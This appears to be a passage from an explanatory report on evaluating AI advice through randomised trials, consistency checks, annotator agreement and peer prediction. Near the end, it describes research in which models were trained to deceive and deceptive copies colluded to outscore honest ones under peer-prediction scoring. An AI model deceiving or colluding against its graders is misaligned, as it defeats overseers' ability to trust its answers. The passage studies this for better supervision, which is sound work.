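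It is also unclear how well success in Freeciv predicts success with real decisions. Models that did well on ordinary yes-or-no questions about the game tended to do well on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions, with a rank correlation of 0.43 across 30 models. Nobody has made the same comparison for causal forecasts. The game's rules never change and simple programs control the rival civilisations, whereas a real supplier may respond to losing an order by cutting its prices. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute is working on a larger test of conditional forecasts.

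## Randomised trials of AI advice

When doctors choose who gets a drug, frail patients may end up mostly in one group, and no calculation can correct for frailty that nobody recorded. If a coin toss decides instead, the groups will be roughly balanced in frailty and in everything else about the patients that could affect the outcome. Each group then shows what would have happened to the other, apart from chance differences that shrink as the trial grows. A trial can also test advice that nobody has followed before, which old records can't do. But it measures only averages, so it can't show what the other treatment would have done for a particular patient.

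### What the coin toss decides

A trial of AI advice can randomise three things, and each answers a different question:

| What the trial randomises | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a person sees the advice | Does offering the advice improve outcomes? | Half of a clinic's staff see the AI's comments on their notes |
| Whether the advice is carried out | Is the AI's choice better than the person's? | When a buyer and the AI prefer different suppliers, a coin toss picks one |
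| Which system gives the advice | Is the new system better than the old one? | Half of the cases go to each version |

The first design measures the advice and people's use of it together. Suppose doctors and an AI disagree about 20% of patients, and 70% of those patients recover with the AI's choice but only 60% with the doctor's. If doctors always took the advice, recovery across all patients would rise by two percentage points. If they took it in only one in five disagreements, recovery would rise by 0.4 points, and the trial would need about 25 times as many patients to detect the gain. A smaller trial would probably miss the gain, even though the AI's choices are much better.

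Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, also argue that a trial may find no benefit because the tool delivers its help badly. Trials of diagnostic tests have a similar problem. According to Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs*, a disappointing trial can't show whether the test is no more accurate, doctors use its results badly or the treatment doesn't work.

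An evaluator can partly correct for ignored advice by dividing the effect by the share of cases in which the advice changed the decision. In the example, doctors changed the treatment of 4% of patients and recovery rose by 0.4 points, so the patients whose treatment changed gained 10 points on average. This calculation assumes that seeing the advice affects patients only by changing their treatment, and that the advice never leads a doctor to do the opposite of what it recommends. It also multiplies the random error by 25, so it can't make up for too small a trial. It doesn't measure the quality of the advice that doctors rejected, which may have been worse.

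### Cancers that appear between screenings

The largest trial here does not use radiologists' agreement as its measure. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, in which 105,934 Swedish women had breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every scan. With AI, the system assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. The trial therefore tested a whole procedure, in which part of the AI's advice took effect automatically.

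The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the procedure narrowly met this standard. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction. That is the best single estimate, but chance could easily produce a difference this large (p = 0.41). The trial is good evidence that the AI procedure doesn't miss many more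 dangerous cancers than screening without AI, and the procedure also reduced the radiologists' workload.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer (p = 0.031), but sensitivity is a less demanding measure. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The size of that fall is uncertain, but it suggests that many of the extra cancers would not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, but some may be slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm, and sensitivity counts those as successes too.

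### Better ratings, similar outcomes

In Nairobi, a health worker named Njeri heard an unusual whoosh in a baby's chest, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that she would normally have missed the problem, and credited an AI tool that checks her work. One case shows that the advice can matter, but not how often it helps or does harm.

Penda Health, a network of Kenyan clinics, has a tool called AI Consult that uses an OpenAI model to check a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a serious one. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked for Penda or OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The result is promising,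 but it depends on experts' opinions of the care.

A later randomised trial also measured what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Researchers phoned patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing whose officer had the tool. Treatment counted as a failure if, for example, a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had suffered from a missed diagnosis. Two Kenyan physicians, who also didn't know which group the patient was in, independently reviewed each reported event.

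| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a better expert rating for the recorded diagnosis | 1.74 times as high | |
| Odds of a better expert rating for the treatment plan | 1.71 times as high | |
| Treatment failed within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Patient went to hospital or died within 14 days | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the two groups of officers were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without it; at another, the numbers were 90 and 585. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The tool may therefore have helped a little or not at all.

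The ratings may have improved much more clearly than the outcomes for several reasons. About 98% of patients had no treatment failure even without AI, which left little room for improvement. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. Officers could also copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, which may have improved the notes more than the care. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the experts' ratings in its headline and the lack of a significant change for patients underneath, so hospital staff who read only the headline would probably expect too much from the tool.

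Officers also ignored much of the advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored 23.2%. The physicians considered the officers' response unjustified in 72% of cases. These expert opinions don't prove that following more alerts would have helped patients, but they suggest that the advice alone doesn't explain the weak result. OpenAI calls the difference between what models can do and how people use them the "model-implementation gap".

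### Advice that helped some firms and hurt others

Researchers can measure business results without an expert's judgement. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, from poultry farms to internet cafés. About half got an adviser based on GPT-4 that they could message on WhatsApp. The others got guides to running a business. The owners reported their revenue and profits in four surveys over the next two months.

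The average effect was close to zero. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, finds that the AI made businesses with below-median results before the trial do nearly 10% worse, while those above the median may have done over 15% better. The loss is better established than the gain, which had a p-value of 0.07 in the working paper. Before they saw the results, Otis and colleagues had planned to compare strong and weak businesses, so they didn't search through many groups for a striking difference. They had also planned to compare men with women, and owners who had already used ChatGPT with those who hadn't, and found no difference in either comparison.

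Strong and weak owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. A program trained to tell the two groups apart from their questions did no better than guessing. The difference in results seems to come from what the owners did with the advice, which averaged about 24 suggestions each. Among the weaker businesses, owners with the AI were 12 percentage points more likely than those without it to mention advertising or cutting prices, which can reduce profits if sales don't rise enough. Stronger owners more often described changes specific to their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or stocking a popular car-wash detergent. This explanation comes from exploratory analysis of the owners' descriptions, so it is less certain than the difference in results.

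A buyer who saw only the average would conclude that the adviser had no effect, when it probably harmed some users. The trial also measured the combined effect of the adviser's list of suggestions and the owner's choice among them. An adviser that recommended one option might produce quite different results, because weak owners would not have to pick out the good ideas themselves.

### A judge with and without a formula

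Ben-Michael and colleagues used the randomised bail trial in Dane County to compare three ways of deciding: the judge alone, the judge with the formula's recommendation and the formula alone. Despite the problem of selective labels, they could work out exactly how the advice changed the number of mistakes. An invented example shows how:

| Per 1,000 cases | Judge alone | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
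| Released, then committed a crime | 100 | 85 |
| Released, committed no crime | 600 | 595 |
| Had to pay cash bail | 300 | 320 |

Because the cases were split at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would commit no crime if released. The judge released five fewer of these people after seeing the advice, so five more must have faced a needless demand for bail. The advice prevented 15 mistaken releases and added five needless demands, so it reduced mistakes by ten overall. This assumes the advice affects the defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision.

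In the real trial, the judge agreed with the formula in 75.5% of cases after seeing its recommendation and in 69.9% without it. The advice made no significant difference to the judge's mistakes about missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. The formula alone would have made more mistakes than the judge in predicting violent crime, so the lack of improvement can't be explained by the judge failing to follow good advice.

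For violent crime, the judge alone did better than the formula if a needless demand for bail is counted as at least 35% as bad as a mistaken release. Below that threshold, the data were inconclusive. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that showing the judge the formula's recommendation was worthwhile only for defendants with several high risk scores. Showing it only in those cases would reduce mistakes about new crimes by about one percentage point.

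### When people change during the trial

People may follow an AI's advice at first and later ignore it, or come to trust it too much. Of the 274 trials of algorithmic advice that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes. The researchers distinguish four effects, which these invented error rates illustrate:

| Situation | Errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Doctor who has never had the AI | 10 |
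| Doctor using the AI for the first time | 6 |
| Doctor who has used it for six months | 9 |
| The same experienced user on a case without the AI | 12 |

The immediate effect is four fewer errors. Habituation, a growing tendency to ignore the alerts, adds three back, so the overall effect is one fewer error. The skilling effect is how much having used the AI changes doctors' performance once they lose it. Here, they make two more errors than if they had never had it.

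These changes can mislead a trial that randomly assigns each case to be decided with or without the AI. After six months, the trial would find 9 errors per 100 cases with the AI and 12 without it, so the AI would appear to prevent three errors per 100. But a hospital that had never bought the AI would make only one more error per 100 than a hospital that had, so the AI would have caused the other two errors itself.

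Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising doctors instead of cases. Some doctors always have the AI, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at different times. This design measures all four effects but usually takes more doctors. The Nairobi trial also randomised clinicians, partly because what they learned from the AI with one patient could carry over to the next. In Dane County, the same judge handled cases with and without advice. An earlier analysis found no sign that advice on one case affected later ones, but the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

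### Slow trials, new models and rare harms

The first objection to trials is that they take too long. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. The Nairobi trial, which tested GPT-4o, recruited its patients in less than three months, but its results appeared almost a year after the last one joined. By then, OpenAI had released much stronger models. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" rather than a lasting estimate of what AI can do.

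An old trial result is still useful for questions whose answers don't depend much on the model. If clinicians fully follow only a fifth of serious alerts, a more accurate model may not help much until the clinic changes how it presents the alerts. But a trial of GPT-4o can't show whether a newer model gives better advice.

A trial can also continue while the model changes. A clinic could keep a random tenth of its clinicians on the old procedure, record which version handled each case, and compare each version's results with those of the old procedure in the same weeks. The pooled data would show whether it helps to use whichever version is current. Results for any single version would be less certain, because each would have fewer cases. Once the AI is clearly better than the old procedure, withholding it becomes hard to justify, and the clinic should randomise between the current version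 and the next one instead. Changing versions would make it harder to measure how users adapt, since Wang and Baiocchi's method assumes that the system stays the same.

Changes in rare harms are harder to detect. Suppose 3.5 patients per 1,000 normally die or go to hospital, and AI advice would reduce this by a fifth. Detecting the change would take about 200,000 patients, even if the trial randomised patients individually. Advisers to the Nairobi trial calculated that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial.

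The reviewers found no serious harm caused by the AI among the 4,693 patients in its group, but the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1 in 1,560. If an event happens with probability $p$ in each case, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. In a network with 500,000 visits a year, a rate of 1 in 1,560 would mean about 320 serious harms a year. A trial of ordinary size can rule out only common harms, so the clinic has to keep looking for rare ones after it adopts the system.

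### Randomising only the disagreements

When the AI and the expert make the same choice, the patient gets the same treatment whichever one the researchers follow. These cases add chance variation but no information about which adviser is better. Researchers can run a more efficient trial by asking both for a recommendation, carrying it out if the two agree, and choosing between them at random if they don't. The expert has to record a choice before seeing the AI's.

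In the earlier example, 70% of the disputed patients recovered with the AI's choice and 60% with the doctor's. If 80% of the other patients recover, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level needs about this many patients:

| Share of patients on whom they disagree | Randomise everyone | Randomise only disagreements | Patients to assess to find those disagreements |
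|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13,900 | 700 | 3,500 |
| 5% | 206,000 | 700 | 14,000 |

The ten-point difference in the disputed cases shrinks to two points across all patients when 20% are disputed, and to half a point when only 5% are. Randomising only the disputed cases avoids this dilution. With 20% disputed, such a trial has to assess about a quarter as many patients as one that randomises everyone, and follow up only a twentieth as many. In a medical example from *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers* (Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues, 2011), this design needed just over a quarter as many participants as a conventional trial. The sample size depends on the disagreement rate and other quantities that the planner has to guess in advance, so it may need adjusting once the trial has started.

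This design tests the advice itself, because the coin toss prevents the doctor from ignoring it. It can also show that the AI is better in only one kind of disagreement, such as when it recommends treating a patient whom the doctor would send home. The trial doesn't show how often doctors would follow the AI afterwards, so a hospital that leaves the final decision to them still needs a trial of the first kind.

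*Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* raises three objections. Staff know that a case is disputed, which may affect how they treat the patient. Knowing this may also make patients and staff less willing to take part. And patients whose cases are disputed may differ from the rest, so the result may not apply to everyone. The last objection matters less when choosing between two advisers, because the choice doesn't affect the other patients. The first two are more serious. A doctor who feels sure the AI is wrong may keep that patient out of the trial, which would leave only cases where the doctor had doubts.

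Hooper and colleagues suggest making the random assignment before anyone knows the two results, so that nobody can select patients based on the disagreement. Hot and colleagues describe a design in which both tests are done but staff see only one result. A company could do this by having one employee make the choice and another carry it out. The second employee would be told to order from supplier B without knowing whether the buyer or the AI chose it. Neither method makes it acceptable to choose at random when one option is clearly dangerous, so the trial needs a rule for excluding such cases and a record of how often anyone uses it.

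Disagreements between an algorithm and a human screener are also informative in hiring. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* describes a field experiment in which candidates whom only the algorithm chose were 14% more likely to pass an interview and receive a job offer than candidates whom both chose. The interviews were double-blind, so the interviewers couldn't favour the algorithm's choices. But an offer depends on the interviewers' judgement, so job performance would be a better measure.

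Even this design needs many decisions. If the valve company places one order a week and disagrees with its AI on a fifth of them, it will have about ten disputed orders a year, so collecting 700 would take about 70 years. If 80% of the AI's choices arrived on time and only 50% of the buyer's did, about 70 disputed orders would be enough, but collecting them would still take nearly seven years. A company of this size would do better to run the trial jointly with other buyers, or to start with small, frequent purchases.

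## Judging advice when outcomes come late or never

Suppose a coastal town asks an AI system whether to raise its sea wall. The system recommends raising it because it estimates a 30% chance that a flood will rise above the present wall by 2060. A trial can't help the town decide, because its result would come no sooner than the flood.

When outcomes come late or never, people can instead judge a system by its record on short-term questions, but nobody knows how far into the future such skill extends. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study of how well people told events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Superforecasters did this as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead, which is a big advantage but still covers less than a year. Astral Codex Ten points out that the one encouraging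 study of 25-year forecasts tested only human forecasters. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, most arguments about long-range forecasting are anecdotal, with optimists listing a few old predictions that look prescient and pessimists listing a few that failed badly.

Skill at short-term forecasting may also fail when the world changes quickly. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved math problems, by the end of the year. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, which works badly when the past is a poor guide. These misses may all come from one shared mistake about AI, so they don't prove the method is generally unsound. But a forecast for 2060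 leaves a lot of time for something unprecedented to happen.

Until then, the town can check the system's answers against each other, against the answers of people and other systems, and against early signs of the outcome.

### Answers that contradict each other

Suppose the system also puts the chance of such a flood by 2070 at 25%. Any flood that comes by 2060 has also come by 2070, so the chance by 2070 can't be lower than the chance by 2060. The town can therefore tell today that at least one of the two figures is wrong.

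A *consistency check* tests whether a system's answers obey a rule that any correct set of answers must obey. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such checks for systems whose individual answers people can't grade. They started with Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). A beginner can't judge whether a rating is right, but can name several changes that shouldn't affect it:

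| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board that has no pawns | 200,000 | 19.1% | 0.6% | 0.08% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.7% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 7.1% | 0.02% | Under 0.01% |
| Swap White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

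Large failures were rare, but rotating one board raised White's estimated chance of winning from 1% to 71%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a blunder that let the opponent force checkmate. Letting Leela search four times as many positions only halved the number of failures. A program that looked for failures found up to 40 times as many as random sampling did, so a low failure rate on random cases can make a system look more reliable than it is.

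Leela beats every human player despite these mistakes. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but it doesn't show that the user would do better without the system. The town should ask its own engineers the same questions before it rejects its AI as inconsistent.

Fluri and colleagues also tested two language models on forecasts, mostly about events that were years away. The table gives the share of tests in which each model broke the rule badly:

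| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 31% | 13% |
| Totals that can only rise, and records that can only fall, do so over time | 42% | 16% |
| $P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$ | 69% | 59% |

In the first two rows, a bad failure is a gap of more than 20 percentage points. In the last row, it is a gap of more than four points, so the high figures there partly reflect a stricter test. When the researchers repeated identical questions, random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the bad failures.

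Such checks also suit bail decisions, whose outcomes are often missing. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the records of 1,560 suspects, then made some of the records worse. In about 5% of cases, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on the worse one. Another model judged whether court cases involved a human rights violation. When the researchers reworded the fact that this model relied on most, half of its "no violation" decisions flipped.

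These models are old, and later ones contradict themselves less. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models handled nested and mutually exclusive events correctly. But Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, still found many contradictions in a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with web search. The town should ask each related question separately, as they did, which is a harder test because the system can't make a new answer fit its earlier ones.

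### How well contradictions predict errors

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures a forecaster's inconsistency by the risk-free profit a gambler could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance when only one can win. For 60p each, the gambler sells the forecaster two bets, one on each candidate, that pay £1 if that candidate wins. The gambler collects £1.20 and pays out at most £1.

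Their actual measure replaces these bets with logarithmic scores. Let $p$ be the stated probability of an event and $q$ the stated probability of its opposite. The gambler picks a single probability $r$ for the event and earns the difference between their own scores and the forecaster's on the two questions. This profit is $2\ln r - \ln[p(1-q)]$ if the event happens and $2\ln(1-r) - \ln[(1-p)q]$ if it doesn't. The gambler guarantees the most by choosing the $r$ that makes the two amounts equal, which gives

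$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

If $p$ and $q$ add up to 100%, the profit is zero. If they are 50% and 60%, the profit is 0.010. If they are 89% and 1%, their sum is also ten points away from 100%, but the profit is 0.057, because a risk of 1% is very different from the 11% that would be consistent with 89%.

Paleka and colleagues then tested whether forecasters with larger violations also had worse Brier scores once the outcomes were known. The table shows how strongly the two were correlated:

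| What the tester measures | Correlation on questions from forecasting websites | On questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of $P(A) \times P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Violations of the limits that $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ set on $P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| An event and its opposite not adding up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
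| Errors on a college-level exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined measure was only slightly better than the exam, which has nothing to do with forecasting. Models that are good at one task tend to be good at others, so some of the correlation would appear whatever the tester measured. The conditional rule in the first row did much better. Its 0.92 is the best result from ten rules, so chance probably raised it a little, but a longer version of the same rule also did well on both sets of questions (0.78 and 0.75). The rule may work because a forecaster can't satisfy it without some idea of how events affect one another. These results come from a small group of models from 2024 and from questions that resolved within months.

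The study compared whole systems, so the town can use it to choose between two of them, but not to check whether the 30% is right. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Once those questions resolve, researchers can test whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

### Consistent and wrong

If the town's system raises its 2070 figure from 25% to 35%, the contradiction disappears, whether the true chance of a flood is 5% or 80%. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question also passes several of the checks, including the rule about opposites. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy one or two rules, the forecasts followed those rules more closely but did not reliably become more accurate.

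Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of removing contradictions from the GPT-5.1 forecasts, using 1,587 questions from ForecastBench:

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Change in violations of the adding-up rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a language model with no special training to reconcile the answers | +4.0% | −100% |
| Move the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
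| Average ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Train a model to reconcile the answers using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |

The first method removed every measured contradiction but made the forecasts worse. The most accurate method left some contradictions in place, and most of its gain came from the reasoning, without which the improvement fell to 2.7%. So a buyer shouldn't take perfect consistency as a sign of accuracy, particularly if the vendor has added a final step that forces the numbers to be consistent.

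More checks of this kind can't solve the problem. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) draws on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which proves that a set of probabilities is safe from every guaranteed-profit scheme if and only if it fits some possible set of beliefs that obeys the laws of probability. A system that passes the full test has therefore passed every test of logic that anyone could apply to those answers, but its beliefs could still be badly wrong.

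Andrews describes a similar test for choices. If a system recommends one purchase when another was affordable, it shouldn't later recommend the second when the first costs less. In a study Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on tests of this kind, better than people did, although the same model broke the forecasting rules badly. The choice tests were fairly easy, with only two goods and a limited number of budgets. Still, the results show that a system can be almost perfectly consistent on one task and inconsistent on a related one.

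### What imperfect labels can prove

When several people have judged the same cases but nobody will ever learn the right answers, how much they agree with one another limits how accurate they can be. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) uses this limit to show that a model is better than the average annotator (a person who labels the cases).

Let $a_i$ be the accuracy of annotator $i$. Two annotators agree whenever both are right. Assume that when one of them is right, the other is at least as likely to be right as usual. Then both are right with a probability of at least $a_i a_j$, so they agree at least that often. Averaging over all $K^2$ pairs of annotators, including each one paired with themselves, gives

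$$\bar{a}^2 = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j \le \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} P(i \text{ agrees with } j).$$

The annotators' average accuracy, $\bar{a}$, therefore can't exceed the square root of the right-hand side. Suppose each pair of different annotators agrees on 81% of cases. If all the annotators are equally accurate, their accuracy is at most $\sqrt{0.81}$, or 90%. If their accuracy varies, the proved cap is a little higher, because the right-hand side also includes each annotator's 100% agreement with themselves. The cap is then 91.0% for ten annotators, 92.1% for five and 93.5% for three.

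The model's accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with the majority of annotators if, when the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. Both rates count the cases where the model and the majority are right. The agreement rate also counts the cases where the model repeats the majority's mistake, while accuracy also counts the cases where the model is right and the majority is wrong.

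A model that agrees with the majority of five annotators 93% of the time is therefore better than the average annotator, whose accuracy is at most 92.1%. With three annotators, the same 93% would be just below the proved cap. The margins are small, so the test needs a lot of data. By Xu and colleagues' cautious formula, it would take about 50,000 cases to show with 95% confidence that 93% is above the five-annotator cap. If the annotators are equally accurate and the cap is 90%, about 5,000 cases are enough.

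Xu and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 pairs of sentences, where the task was to say whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The proved cap for the annotators was 90.4%, and the best model agreed with the majority 91.9% of the time. They report over 99.9% confidence that the model was better, but they used the lower, approximate cap of 87.9%. With the proved cap, their formula gives only about 70% confidence. On a task that sorted film reviews into five grades, the best model's floor was 59% and the proved cap was 79%, so the method couldn't show whether the model was better than the annotators.

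The floor does not hold if the model has learned the annotators' shared mistakes. Imagine that five annotators label 1,000 yes-or-no cases. All five are right on 700 easy ones. On each of the other 300, three share the same misconception and only two are right, and the correct pair varies from case to case. Any two annotators then agree on 82% of cases on average, and the proved cap is 92.5%.

| | True accuracy | Agreement with the majority | Certified as better than the average annotator? |
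|---|---|---|---|
| Average annotator | 82% | | |
| Model that copies the majority | 70% | 100% | Yes |
| Flawless model | 100% | 70% | No |

The method certifies the copier, which is worse than the people it supposedly beats, and fails to certify the flawless model. Expert labels can cause the same reversal. Replacing the people with AI models may not help, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

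Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on images with known answers, and the assumptions held. They recommend obtaining a few true answers in any real application too. A hospital could do this by paying for a definitive laboratory test on a small random sample of scans. The sample has to include scans on which the model and the majority agree, because any mistakes they share will be among those scans.

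### Rating sources by how well they predict one another

If an evaluator lacks even a small set of true answers, they can ask people to predict each other's answers. Drazen Prelec proposed one way to do this, the *Bayesian truth serum*, in 2004. As *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains, the evaluator asks each person for their own answer and for the share of other people they expect to give each answer.

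Suppose 100 engineers say whether a bridge needs major repairs. Forty know about a hidden fault in this type of bridge, while the others have never heard of it.

| Engineers | Their answer | Share they expect to say "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 40 who know about the fault | Yes | 35% |
| 60 who don't | No | 10% |

Only 40% of the engineers said "yes", so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. But on average they had predicted that just 20% would say it. *Machine Truth Serum* (2019) describes Prelec and colleagues' rule for such cases, which is to choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. The rule works here because the engineers who know about the fault also know that many others don't, while those who haven't heard of it expect nearly everyone to say "no".

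The serum also rewards people for giving surprisingly popular answers. In a simplified version, the reward is the logarithm of the answer's actual share divided by its average predicted share. A "yes" earns $\ln(0.40/0.20) = 0.69$ and a "no" earns $\ln(0.60/0.80) = -0.29$. Prelec proved that, in a large group, answering honestly gives each person the highest expected reward if everyone else is honest and they all reason from the same starting beliefs.

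This needs many respondents, because the evaluator compares the predictions with how often people gave each answer. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), the advantage of honesty shrinks towards zero when everyone already knows how common each answer is, or when people give the same answer for different reasons. The serum also can't supply knowledge that nobody has. If none of the engineers had heard of the fault, all 100 would say "no". They would probably have predicted slightly less than 100% "no" answers, so the wrong answer would be surprisingly popular.

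Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted a related method, *peer prediction*, to language models. In their slides for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn? Most people say three, but the answer is four, because going round the larger circle adds an extra turn. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say three. Someone who says three is unlikely to guess that anyone will say four. An evaluator who can't do the geometry can therefore identify the better-informed person by asking each to predict the other. (The authors of an American college entrance exam got this question wrong in 1982, so their answer key would have failed the better candidate.)

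In the full method, one model's answer is the source and another model's answer is the target. A third model, the predictor, estimates the probability of the target before and after reading the source. The source earns

$$\ln P(\text{target} \mid \text{source}) - \ln P(\text{target}).$$

If the source raises the probability from 20% to 50%, it scores 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 10%, it scores −0.69. The evaluator averages these scores over many targets. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs, none can gain by lying while the others are honest. This is still approximately true when their beliefs differ, provided the group is large and varied.

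The predictor can be much weaker than the models it helps to grade. The researchers trained one model to deceive, then retrained it using scores from a predictor about one-sixtieth its size. The retrained model recovered most of its lost accuracy. The method still worked against deceptive models more than 100 times the predictor's size. An AI judge, which grades answers directly, did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were only 5 to 20 times its size.

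The method is less convincing as a test of whether individual answers are correct. The correlation between score and correctness was 0.19 with one small predictor but −0.16 with a predictor 14 times larger, so choosing the wrong predictor would favour wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest using questions with known answers to choose the predictor. Results also varied by subject. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. This is unfortunate because people can often check mathematics by other means, and they most need such a method for questions they can't check.

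Peer prediction also fails when models share mistakes, because it rewards a source for helping to predict other models' answers, whether or not those answers are right. Suppose most models wrongly report that a bridge is safe, and the predictor gives a "safe" answer a 60% probability. A source that repeats the mistake might raise this to 90% and score 0.41, while a source that correctly warns of danger might lower it to 40% and score -0.41. This can happen without the models conspiring, since Kim and colleagues found that good models share many errors.

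Deliberate collusion has the same effect. In one experiment with four copies of a model, the deceptive copies outscored the honest ones once they made up at least half the group. A weaker predictor resisted this better, but Qiu and colleagues regard the problem as unsolved. They also admit that if only one model knows a fact and the others' answers don't reflect it at all, that model gains nothing by revealing it. A model that is far ahead of its peers may often be in this position. The researchers recommend a large and varied group, but call this more a rule of thumb than a robust solution.

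### Early signs of a late outcome

When an outcome is certain to come but slow, an evaluator can look for something that predicts it. A company might want to know whether AI advice about discounts will raise revenue over 18 months, but have only one month to decide. It can calculate a *surrogate index*, which *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines as a prediction of the long-run outcome from short-term measurements and background information:

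1. Use past customers, whose 18-month revenue the company knows, to work out how early behaviour predicts later revenue.
2. Run a randomised trial of the advice for one month and record the same early behaviour.
3. Predict each customer's 18-month revenue and compare the averages for the two groups.

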